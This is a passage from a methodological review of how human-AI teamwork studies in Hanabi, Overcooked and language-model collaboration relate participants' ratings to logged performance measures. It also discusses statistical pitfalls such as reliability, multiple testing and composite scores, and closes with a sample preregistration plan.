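Siu and colleagues defined mistakes using the game-theory concept of a dominated move, a move that is worse than another available move whatever the other player does. They counted only mistakes visible within a single turn, since few people can calculate many moves ahead. Examples are discarding a card that the agent knows it could play and playing a card that it knows will not fit.

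Agents that discarded playable cards more often had lower teamwork ratings. With RandomBot excluded, the fitted line predicts a rating nine points lower, out of 35, for each additional percentage point of turns spent on such discards. That estimate goes well beyond the data, because none of the seven competent agents made this mistake on more than 0.5 per cent of its turns. The line predicts a difference of about four and a half points between the most and least careful of the seven.

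Across all eight agents, those that more often played cards they should have known were unplayable unexpectedly had higher ratings. This is probably because RandomBot and HolmesBot, which people disliked, lose their games so early that they rarely know enough about a card to make this mistake. The correlation was close to zero without RandomBot and negative without HolmesBot as well. Among the remaining six agents, each additional percentage point in the rate of this mistake went with a rating about 6.5 points lower.

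Better evidence that people notice such mistakes comes from a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". Participants could press it at any time and knew that it would not affect the agent. The researchers deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves. Of the presses that followed a play, 43 per cent were for a card that the agent's information already showed to be unplayable. Of those that followed a discard, 13 per cent were for a card that its information showed to be playable. In games between agents, these two mistakes together account for at most about 1.5 per cent of a competent agent's turns, so people picked them out far more often than chance would explain.

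People also pressed the button for many moves that were not mistakes by this definition, including 87 per cent of the discards they questioned. Some may have been errors that only show up over several turns, and others may have been sensible moves that a human would not have made. An agent can therefore lose goodwill by making a good move that looks bad. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid such moves or having agents explain them beforehand.

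It is less certain how much the mistakes matter for the rating. Siu and colleagues did not report whether the people who pressed the button most also gave the lowest ratings. They suggest that people disliked Other-Play and Any-Play partly because these agents played unplayable cards, which they did on 1.2 per cent of their turns. But two of the Off-Belief agents, which people liked, did so on 1.0 per cent. Such a small difference can hardly explain the gap in ratings, unless the agents made many more of these mistakes with people than with each other.

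### Overcooked studies in which the best scorer also got the best ratings

In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the TALENTS agent compares its partner's moves with the predictions of several typical strategies and keeps updating its estimate of which one the partner is following. The two rival agents, BR and GAMMA, do not do this. BR trained with a varied population of partners, and GAMMA trained with simulated partners that a generative model had produced from such a population.

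When teamed with people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both comparison agents. Its ratings for fluency and trust were significantly higher than BR's, but not the other agent's. The paper's opening summary of the results says that TALENTS was rated higher than both, which the detailed tests do not support. The results for coordination, satisfaction and workload appear only in a chart, without test statistics in the text.

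The effects on scores and ratings were about the same size. Partial eta squared, calculated from the published test statistics, is 0.065 for the score, 0.066 for fluency and 0.050 for trust. The ratings may have missed significance against GAMMA only because fewer people's answers remained after data cleaning. But the researchers tested five questionnaires, and a strict correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. The score (p = 0.003) meets that threshold, but fluency (p = 0.02) and trust (p = 0.04) do not. The study therefore gives good evidence of a higher score and weaker evidence that people noticed a better partner.

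The same pattern appears in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, where 73 people played with six agents. The agent with the highest scores, CECP, had trained with many partners in many different kitchens. Players also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the other agents.

In McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), *Controllable Complementarity*, 59 people played one 45-second round with each of two agents in the same kitchen, then said which partner they preferred instead of rating them. They did this twice in each of the five standard kitchens. One agent had trained only with copies of itself, and the other had trained with Behavior Shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs and changes them at random so that it gets used to many styles of play.

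In four kitchens, the Behavior Shaping agent scored higher and most people preferred it. Neither was true in Forced Coordination, where the rewards affected only the jobs of the cook beside the pots, so training did little to prepare the agent for handing over ingredients.

Ratings understandably agree with scores in studies like these, because the new agent is noticeably better and players can see how many dishes they deliver. But the ratings then add little information beyond the score, and researchers cannot tell whether people liked how the agent worked or only the result. To separate the two, researchers need agents that behave differently but earn similar scores.

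### Agents that model their partner and send messages

Zhang and colleagues came close to such a comparison in their 2024 study of the burger kitchen, which tested a language-model agent with and without a module that infers its partner's intentions. Every 75 steps, the module writes a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and the agent uses it to plan its work. When the agent played with a fixed program, the module raised its average score from 115.5 to 136. When it played with people, the best score out of three games was about the same with or without the module.

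The 68 participants nonetheless reported that the agent with the module understood them better, a small to moderate difference of 0.34 standard deviations. They also found it slightly easier to understand (0.18). People apparently noticed a change in behaviour that the score did not reflect.

The paper's table of average ratings casts some doubt on this finding. According to the text, people in every group felt better understood by the agent with the module. In the table, however, people who could send messages to the agent but received none gave it 3.59 out of 5 with the module and 4.00 without. Averaged over all 68 participants, the ratings in the table differ by only about 0.08 points, far too little to produce the published effect. If the table has that group's two columns swapped by mistake, the corrected difference is 0.28, which roughly matches the text. The finding is plausible, but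 it depends on whether the text or the table is right.

The study also varied who could send messages: both the person and the agent, only the person, only the agent, or neither. Each of these four groups had 16 to 18 people. People sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need bread". The table gives averages over both versions of the agent. Scores are each player's best of three games, and ratings run from 1 to 5.

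| Messages | Score | "Working fluently together" | "The agent understands me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Only the person sends | 172 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Only the agent sends | 169 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Both send | 164 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The group with two-way messaging had the lowest scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the extra burden. Many participants said that writing messages got in the way of cooking and that they had little time to read the agent's messages. Most sent fewer than one message per game. But this group did not give the lowest ratings. Its members felt as well understood as those in the other groups and rated fluency the same as the group with no messages, which had the highest scores.

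The two groups that could send messages felt best understood, even though they rarely sent any. Perhaps people feel better understood when they know they could speak up. But the groups are small and each had different people rating the agents, so rating differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points may be chance. Scores with no messages and with two-way messages also differed by only about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger.

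When asked in the open questions how they could tell that the agent understood them, participants mostly described its actions, for example that it did a different job from theirs instead of duplicating it. Contribution rate would not record this, because it only counts how many steps each partner completes. A measure of how often both players start the same job at the same time would be closer to what participants described.

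### Control over the agent

The second experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez is the clearest evidence that people value something beyond the score. All 116 participants played with the same Behavior Shaping agent, which has settings for how much it should deliver dishes and put onions in the pot. Each setting could be "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage". The experiment compared three conditions:

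- the participant chose the settings before the round;
- the software chose them at random and displayed them;
- the software chose them at random and kept them hidden.

Participants played three rounds under each condition in each of two kitchens. After each round they marked on a line how strongly they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with. The researchers converted the marks to a 21-point scale and used a statistical model to estimate how much each condition changed the ratings, holding the number of dishes, the kitchen and the settings constant.

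| Change in rating | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings displayed, compared with hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person, compared with hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

More dishes still led to better ratings. After controlling for the number of dishes, choosing the agent's settings raised its effectiveness rating by about as much as one and a quarter extra dishes. Seeing the settings without being able to change them raised the predictability rating but had no clear effect on the other two ratings.

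Choosing the agent's settings also raised people's expectations. Ratings were higher when people thought the agent had followed its settings, and this mattered more when they had chosen the settings themselves. Participants judged for themselves whether the agent had followed its settings, so someone annoyed with it for another reason could have marked it down on everything. A log of the agent's actions under each setting would provide an independent check.

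Before a final round in each kitchen, participants chose which kind of partner they wanted, and most chose the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings earned as much or more on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner over a higher score. That is possible, especially since participants earned a bonus for every dish, but they had played only a few rounds and may not have known which settings earned the most.

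### Ratings and the cost of working with a language model

A team score doesn't measure how much effort the person spent to reach it. In office work, for example, two people may get equally good travel plans from a language model, one after two short messages and the other after an hour of corrections. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, examined whether people's ratings reflect this difference.

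The data came from 184 sessions in which people worked with an agent on travel plans, data tables or research summaries, and 42 sessions in which people used a chatbot to produce a chart. A language model scored each finished product against a list of criteria. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human judges, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.74 for the two sets of sessions.

To measure the person's effort, the researchers counted tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. They counted the person's tokens in full and the agent's at half, because reading is quicker than writing. If a person writes 200 tokens and the agent 1,000, the effort is 200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700. Among travel plans with the top quality score, effort ranged from 854 to 60,324, a factor of about 70.

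The table gives the correlations for six ratings. Those in the last column control for quality, so a rating that reflects wasted effort should have a clearly negative value there.

| Rating | Sessions | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outcome | 155 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Communication | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Satisfaction | 184 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
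| Speed | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness | 42 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Confidence in the result | 42 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Only satisfaction fell reliably as people had to put in more effort. Confidence rose, perhaps because people trust a result more after they have worked for it. This trust could be mistaken, but it could also be reasonable, since someone who spends longer checking a chart has more grounds for confidence. Imai and colleagues conclude that these ratings measure different things and that researchers should not use one in place of another.

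Some of the evidence is too weak to show that effort makes no difference. With 41 sessions, the correlation of −0.14 for communication is compatible with a true value between about −0.43 and 0.18. Tokens are also a crude measure of effort, because an hour of interesting discussion and an hour of tedious corrections may use the same number.

The quality column is more surprising. None of the six ratings, including people's own rating of the outcome, had more than a weak correlation with the quality of the finished work. This may be partly because generous and strict raters are mixed together, which hides differences that would show up if the same person rated several sessions. People may also care about features of the product that were not on the list of criteria. The link between results and ratings is much weaker here than in the games, where players can count the dishes. Someone who asked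 for help with a task may have no easy way to tell whether the answer is good.

### Five weeks with the same agent

Two ratings of the same teammate can also diverge over time. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams that solved problems in a group chat for about ten minutes each week. Each team included Alex Ivy, a language-model agent that decided when to speak. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement and raised points nobody had considered. In the other eight it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out ideas the group had overlooked.

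After each session, the 48 students in the analysis rated how helpful the agent was and how well their team worked together, the latter through three questions about combining ideas, building on each other's ideas and dealing with disagreements. Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session. Teams with the supportive agent rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. Positive words in the students' spoken reflections showed the same pattern, which makes the change less likely to be an artifact of the three questions.

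These two ratings measure different things, so both can be accurate. Teammates may not find an agent useful if it draws out a quiet student but gives no answers, yet the discussion may improve as more people take part. Students with the supportive agent saw it as part of the group, and they called their agent a teammate more often than students with the challenging agent did. The helpfulness ratings depended on what the agent had done in that session and hardly on how much students had trusted AI beforehand.

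An evaluation after the first session would have favoured the challenging agent on both ratings. After the last session, the choice would have depended on which rating the researcher thought mattered more. Most of the game studies are like the first session, because people spend a few minutes with each agent and never meet it again.

The change over time has another possible explanation. Between the first and second sessions, the researchers loosened the instructions for both agents and changed how they decided when to speak. Nixon and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison between the two roles because both agents changed at the same time, but the revision could have helped one role more than the other. The analysis also covers only four sessions, because a technical fault spoiled the third, and the three collaboration questions had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.64. A repeat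 with more teams and agents that stay the same throughout would show whether the supportive agent needs weeks to have an effect.

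## Validity problems when ratings and logged measures are combined

A study that collects both ratings and logs has to analyse each and then relate the two. Mistakes at any of these steps can hide a real link between ratings and logs or create a false one.

### Parametric tests on Likert data

In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers that used Likert-type questionnaires, from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019. Only three papers had correctly designed and properly tested scales. The table lists the most common faults.

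| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not confirm the assumptions of the statistical test | 56% |
| Used a scale with a design flaw, such as too few items or no reported Cronbach's alpha | 37% |
| Reported the mean and standard deviation of single items | 31% |
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Ran parametric tests on single items without checking for skew | 21% |
| Tested items one by one without correcting for the number of tests | 11% |

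The figure of three in 110 is weak evidence of how many findings are wrong, because a paper that does not mention a check may still have a sound result. Schrum and colleagues stress that they are not refuting any paper's conclusions, and they admit to making the same mistakes in their own earlier work.

The most disputed point is whether parametric tests suit such data. Parametric tests, such as the t-test and analysis of variance (ANOVA), compare averages and assume, among other things, that errors are normally distributed. Non-parametric tests, such as the Wilcoxon tests, use only the order of the answers.

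The argument against parametric tests is that answers to a Likert item have an order but no fixed spacing. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not equal the step from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Suppose everyone gives agent A a 5, while half the people give agent B a 4 and the other half a 7. B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But if people feel that 5 is well above 4 and 7 only a little above 5, the answers 4, 5 and 7 might stand for 4, 5.5 and 6.5. A's average is then 5.5 and B's is 5.25, so the ranking reverses though no answer has changed. A test that uses only the order of the answers gives the same result with either spacing.

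Schrum and colleagues cite simulations in which the t-test produced more false positives than the Wilcoxon test with samples of 5 to 15 people. Other simulations found that ANOVA works for single items when answers are symmetric but not when they are skewed. Answers are often skewed when most participants like an agent, as with the trust ratings in Hoffman's factory study.

On the other side, a well-known study found that the F test, which ANOVA uses, is robust to such violations. For full scales, it found that they did not significantly harm error rates as long as the groups had equal variances. Critics replied that the study had neglected how the test's power depends on the shape of the data. Scales are safer than single items because averaging several items allows many more values and cancels some of the random error. Averaging does not make the steps between answers equal, so a reversal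 like the one above remains possible, mainly when one agent divides opinion and the other does not.

Schrum and colleagues recommend avoiding the dispute by building scales of at least four items, checking the assumptions and then using parametric tests. For single items they advise non-parametric tests, or preferably no tests. Weiss and colleagues went against this advice when they analysed Hoffman's eight statements one at a time, but without a factor analysis there was little reason to add the statements up. Researchers can also run both kinds of test and say beforehand which one they will rely on, but readers need to know if the conclusion depends on the choice.

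### Noise in both measures

Random error weakens the correlation between two measures. If reliability is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose the true correlation between a timing measure and felt fluency is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the ratings and 0.5 for the logged measure. The study will find a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.35, so the timing measure will seem to account for 13 per cent of the variation in ratings instead of 36 per cent. With these reliabilities, even two perfectly correlated qualities would show a correlation of only 0.59.

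Reliabilities this low are normal in psychology. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* reports reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.66 for two common attention tasks that people repeated after three weeks. Correcting for these reliabilities raises a correlation from about 0.3 to about 0.5.

It may seem odd to call a log unreliable when software records every move exactly. But a log of one game is an exact record of a small sample of behaviour, and a player who happens to drop a dish or misread an order will have an untypical idle time. To estimate the reliability, researchers need at least two games with the same agent. If idle times in single games correlate at r, the average over k games has a reliability of

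k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.33, reliability is 0.5 for two games and 0.75 for six. In the example, six games would raise the observed correlation from 0.35 to 0.43. Adding items to the questionnaire also helps.

Researchers can also reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the handover study by Gupte and colleagues, the correlation between felt fluency and the change in human idle time was 0.096. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the corrected value would be 0.16, which is still weak. But with only 30 people, the observed value was compatible with anything up to 0.44, and correcting that limit gives 0.74, so a strong link is still possible. The idle-time measure may also have been less reliable than assumed here, because it was the difference between two noisy measurements, which is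 usually less reliable than either of them.

A correlation corrected for unreliability will be too high, sometimes above 1, if the reliability estimate is too low, and reliability estimates from small studies are imprecise. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected correlation and the reliabilities alongside any corrected correlation.

A measure can also distinguish agents well and still be unreliable for comparing people. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) showed this for laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, for instance, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and nearly everyone is slower when the word names a different colour. The effect is easy to reproduce even with few participants, but the people who show the largest effect the first time often don't show the largest when they repeat the task.

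The same can happen with an agent that often blocks the corridor. Suppose it adds an average of 10 percentage points to people's idle time. The true increase has a standard deviation of 1 point between people, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between this agent and a better one would be obvious, but the reliability of each person's measured increase would be only 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, because the variance between people is 1 and the error variance is 4. These increases would hardly correlate with ratings, even if the extra waiting was the main reason that everyone disliked the agent.

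*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that reliability matters even when comparing groups, contrary to what some researchers conclude, because noise shrinks the differences between groups relative to the spread of scores. If the reliability is 0.5, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations appears as 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. This affects studies such as the one by Carroll and colleagues, where each person played with a single agent. Low reliability is harmless when comparing agents if it arises only because people are alike, but not if the measure is noisy.

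### Correlations across agents and across people

Delay and rating can correlate both positively and negatively in the same data. In an invented study, two people each play with three agents.

| Agent | First player | Second player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 s, rating 5.5 | 1.5 s, rating 6.5 | 1 s, rating 6 |
| B | 1.5 s, rating 4.5 | 2.5 s, rating 5.5 | 2 s, rating 5 |
| C | 2.5 s, rating 3.5 | 3.5 s, rating 4.5 | 3 s, rating 4 |

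Across the three agents' averages, the correlation between delay and rating is −1, because the average rating falls by one point for each extra second of delay. Within each agent it is +1, because the second player has longer delays and gives higher ratings. Pooling all six pairs gives a correlation of −0.45, which describes neither pattern.

The second player may be a slower person who gives more generous ratings. The pattern across agents is the relevant one for improving an agent, because it suggests that a faster agent would get better ratings. The pattern within agents shows whether people who experience longer delays also give higher ratings.

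Studies of real teams usually include very few agents. With three agents, a correlation across their averages has to be stronger than 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and with eight agents it has to be stronger than 0.71. Researchers often avoid this problem by using individual ratings, which gives them hundreds of data points but no longer tests whether ratings and logged measures are correlated across agents.

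In the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, 241 people each rated two agents, giving 482 ratings. Measures that need no human players, such as the variety of moves, have a single value per agent, so they take only eight different values across all 482 ratings. The published p-values fit a test that treats all the ratings as independent, so they make the evidence about agents look much stronger than it is. With so few agents, leaving out RandomBot alone reversed the sign of the correlation for variety of moves. Siu and colleagues corrected for running 18 tests by requiring p-values below 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028, but this does not address the small number of agents.

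Using individual ratings can also understate how well a measure predicts agents' average ratings. A measure with one value per agent cannot explain why two people rate the same agent differently. If only a tenth of the variation in ratings lies between agents, such a measure can reach a correlation of at most √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A correlation of 0.30 would then mean that it predicts the agents' average ratings almost perfectly. The low correlations in the Hanabi study, none above 0.33 with RandomBot excluded, may therefore partly reflect how much people disagreed about the same agent. The team score varies from person to person, so this limit does not apply to it, and comparing its correlation with the others is not quite fair.

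A multilevel model separates these patterns. It is a regression that takes account of which ratings come from the same person and which concern the same agent. A simple version has these parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the agent's average delay + effect of this person's departure from that average + the person's generosity + the agent's other qualities + chance.

For the invented data, the model estimates an effect of −1 for the agent's average delay and +1 for the difference between a given delay and that average. Every rating equals 7 − (agent's average delay) + (this delay − agent's average delay). For the second player with agent C, this is 7 − 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. If each person plays with several agents, the researcher can also add the person's own average delay to the model. The remaining variation in delay shows whether people give lower ratings when they wait longer than is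 usual for both them and that agent.

A study of only three agents can't show much about agents in general, whatever statistical model is used. Researchers can limit their conclusions to those three, but if they are studying delay, a better solution is to program one agent to respond after, say, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds. Any difference in ratings between these versions must then come from the timing, whereas separately trained agents differ in many other ways.

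### One impression behind several ratings

Someone who enjoyed a game may give the agent high marks for fluency, trust and satisfaction without thinking much about each. The three scores will then correlate even if the qualities are unrelated. Psychologists call this shared-method bias, because part of the correlation comes from collecting the scores in the same way. This bias is one possible reason participants in the 2016 study of goal-inferring robots preferred the same robot by a similar margin on all five scores.

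*Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, a study from outside teamwork research, compared people's ratings of how well they keep track of their own thinking with measures of this ability in reasoning and perception tasks. The eight-item questionnaire looked sound, with an alpha of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.53 between its two subscales. Yet people who rated their monitoring more highly tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

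In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a way to detect the problem. Researchers measure at least two constructs with at least two methods each and compare all the correlations. The values below are invented, and reliabilities are in brackets. "Logged fluency" could be functional delay with its sign reversed, and "logged balance" could be the balance of the contribution rates.

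| | Rated fluency | Rated balance | Logged fluency | Logged balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated fluency | (0.80) | | | |
| Rated balance | 0.65 | (0.75) | | |
| Logged fluency | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.60) | |
| Logged balance | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.70) |

The evidence for convergent validity is the correlation between two measures of the same construct, which is 0.30 for fluency and 0.25 for balance. These values should be higher than the correlations between different constructs, especially those that also differ in method. In this matrix they are only slightly higher than the correlations that differ in both construct and method (0.15 and 0.10). People's fluency ratings also correlate much more strongly with their balance ratings (0.65) than with logged fluency, which is a warning sign. Noise does not explain the gap, because after correction for reliability the two ratings correlate at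 0.84, while rated and logged fluency correlate at 0.43.

Some logged measures also share a method. Idle time and concurrent activity depend on the same decision about what counts as acting, and under turn-taking they are arithmetically related. A log-based matrix should therefore include measures based on different events, such as handover delays and completed steps.

The matrix also needs a realistic standard for agreement. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, people's stated attitudes rarely correlate above 0.30 with their behaviour, although one review found an average of 0.38. A correlation of 0.30 between a rating and a log is therefore ordinary. Behavioural measures often agree with each other even less. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* lists twelve publications that correlated the Stroop task with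 another test of ignoring distractions, and the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.23.

*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted pupils' behaviour and school results better than a behavioural task did, at least in the low-income French schools it studied. Two of the three main reasons it cites for why the two kinds of measure diverge are that questionnaires ask how people usually behave, while tasks record how well they can do if they try, and that questionnaires summarise a long period, while a task captures one moment. The difference in period matters less in team studies, because the rating and the log cover the same game. This is a reason to expect somewhat closer agreement than in studies of personality.

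Researchers can reduce shared-method bias when they design the study:

- They can ask for ratings before showing the final score, so that the points influence the answers less.
- They can give half the participants the fluency questions and the other half the trust questions. If agents that rate highly on fluency in one half also rate highly on trust in the other, no single person's mood can be responsible. This requires a fair number of agents.
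- They can include a question that has nothing to do with the partner, such as how attractive the kitchen looked. If its answers correlate at 0.4 with fluency, a good part of the correlation between fluency and trust probably has the same source.

### Many outcomes and selective reporting

If none of the differences in a study is real, each test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent with five independent tests and 40 per cent with ten. Schrum and colleagues cite a 2006 study that tested for links between star signs and more than 200 diseases. Its false positives included a higher chance of going to hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding for Leos and with a broken upper arm for Sagittarians.

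The simplest way to correct for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. When Schrum and colleagues applied it to papers that had tested single items without correction, an average of 40 per cent of each paper's results were no longer significant. The correction is strict, so some of those results may still be real.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's and protects equally well against false positives. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.01 for every test. Under Holm, the second is also significant, because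 0.011 is below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. The procedure stops at the third, because 0.020 is above 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167.

Corrections for multiple tests work only if readers know how many tests researchers ran, and logs make it easy to run many. A researcher might calculate human idle time with and without walking, at three thresholds for short pauses, in three kitchens. That makes 18 results for a single measure. Human idle time is especially open to abuse, since researchers can present either a rise or a fall as an improvement.

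Preregistration deals with this. Researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. The plan names one or two main outcomes, the formula for each, and the direction that would count as better. They can still explore the other logged measures, as long as they label that work as exploration and check any interesting finding in a new study.

### Participants who drop out of the analysis

Researchers usually exclude careless participants, which is sensible but can change the result. The statistics reported in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* imply about 86 people in the comparison of scores and 64 in the comparison of ratings. Of the 119 people recruited, anywhere from 31 to 64 could be in both groups. Scores and ratings could be correlated only for those people, and neither comparison describes them specifically.

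The exclusions may also depend on the agent. Suppose 100 people play with a poor agent. Sixty would rate it 4 on average, and the other 40, who are annoyed by it, would rate it 2.5, so the true average is 3.4. If half of the annoyed people click through the questionnaire and are excluded for failing the trap question, the average among the remaining 80 is 3.63, almost a quarter of a point too high.

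Filters on activity are even riskier. Excluding players who were inactive for a minute removes the longest human idle times, which may have occurred because the agent left those players nothing to do. In that case, the filter deletes the behaviour that the study was meant to measure.

One remedy is to test attention before the first game, when no agent can have influenced the answers. Researchers can also check whether an inactive player left the browser window, which is a better sign of carelessness than a lack of moves. They should report the number of exclusions for each agent and repeat the main analysis with everyone included. A multilevel model also helps because it can use the other games of a person who is missing one, whereas a repeated-measures ANOVA normally discards that person.

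### Composite scores that hide disagreement

Some evaluations merge several measures into a single number, which makes agents easy to rank but loses information, as the invented values below show. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Fluency rating | Team score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

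People enjoy working with agent A, although the team achieves little. They dislike agent C, which scores twice as many points. Averaging the ratings and performance scores makes all three agents look the same. Multiplying them ranks the third agent highest because it has no weak side, but A and C still look the same, even though A needs to help the team achieve more and C needs to be more pleasant to work with.

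Equal weights may also not give the two measures equal influence on an average. If ratings range only from 0.6 to 0.7 across agents while the logged measure ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, ratings can change the average by at most 0.05 and the logged measure by 0.3, so the composite mostly reflects the logged measure. Researchers can standardise both measures to the same spread, but then each agent's score depends on which other agents are in the study. For example, adding one very poor agent can bring the competent agents' scores closer together.

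*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores language-model agents on 101 command-line tasks in which a scripted user adds information, changes requirements and grants or refuses permission while the agent works. The joint score multiplies the share of tasks completed by a collaboration score, which comes from checklists applied to the record of the interaction. No human ratings are involved, but agents can still get similar joint scores with very different levels of task completion and collaboration. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the Terminus-2 framework, completed 54.5 per cent of the tasks with a collaboration score of 14.6, giving a joint score of 8.0 per cent. MiniMax M3, running in Codex, completed 33.7 per cent with a collaboration score of 26.8, giving a joint score of 8.8 per cent.

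Because Liu and colleagues also publish the two components, readers can see this difference and check the arithmetic. For Hy3 in Codex, the joint score is 8.4, but multiplying 27.7 per cent of tasks by a collaboration score of 2.0 per cent gives about 0.6, so one of the figures must be wrong. The separate figures also led to the benchmark's most useful finding, that 91 per cent of successful runs with the scripted user still failed at least one collaboration check.

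Merging trust ratings with reliance can also hide over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers measure trust through people's ratings, their behaviour or a mix of both. In a mixed measure, someone who reports complete trust and accepts every piece of advice gets the highest possible value, even if they should have rejected some of it.

A composite score is reasonable when people have already agreed how much of one thing they would give up for another, for example when a café owner decides that one complaint is as bad as three lost meals. The weights then come from that decision, but the report should still include the components.

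### A reporting plan for an Overcooked study

Suppose a team has trained a new cooking agent to respond faster to its partner and wants to know whether people notice. The team compares three partners in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where passing onions is optional: the new agent, an existing agent, and the new agent with an extra second of delay before it collects anything. The team includes the slowed version to see how much of any difference in ratings comes from timing.

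Each participant plays two three-minute games with each partner. The team recruits 96 people and assigns 16 to each of the six possible orders. Detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two partners, with 80 per cent power at a significance threshold of 0.025, takes about 80 people, so the study can lose about 16. The table gives the rest of the plan.

| Issue | Fixed before the first participant | Published afterwards |
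|---|---|---|
| Ratings | After each partner, four statements on fluency, the three S-TIAS statements on trust and the six raw NASA-TLX ratings, all before the score appears | The exact wording and the answers to every item |
| Main logged measure | Action delay: seconds from the moment an onion lands on the shared counter or a soup finishes until the agent collects it; items that nobody collects count as 10 seconds | The definition, the code and results with caps of 5 and 20 seconds |
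| Exclusions | Attention check before the first game; remove games in which the player left the browser window | Number of exclusions for each partner, and the main results with everyone included |
| Reliability | Alpha for the scales; correlation of action delay between the two games | Both, with a factor analysis of the fluency items |
| Main tests | New against existing agent, on fluency and action delay only, with Holm's method; paired t-test, with the Wilcoxon test as a check | Differences with confidence intervals, whether significant or not |
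| Link between measures | A multilevel model of fluency, with separate effects for the partner and for each person's departure from that partner's average delay | Both effects, not a pooled correlation |
| Everything else | Listed as exploratory | All of it, including measures that showed nothing |

The questionnaire has 13 questions per partner, or 39 in total. A final question about the preferred partner brings it to 40 items, the maximum that Schrum and colleagues recommend. The team can consult the HRI Scale Database to choose or check a scale.

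Suppose 80 people remain and the results look like this.

| | New agent | New agent, slowed | Existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay | 1.6 s | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Fluency (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Soups per game | 8.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

The new agent is faster than the existing one, and people rate it 0.9 points higher. Slowing it down to almost the same delay as the existing agent lowers its rating by only 0.3 points, so timing accounts for about a third of its rating advantage. The other 0.6 points must come from something else, such as which jobs it chooses, and the team can look for this in the exploratory measures.

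The team also reports how the two main measures relate for individual participants. Suppose the new agent had the shorter delay for 65 of the 80 participants, and 57 gave it the higher fluency rating. Both were true for 47 people, which is close to the 46 expected if delay and rating were unrelated (65 × 57 / 80). Both measures favour the new agent on average, but it was hardly more likely to be faster for the people who rated it higher than for the others.
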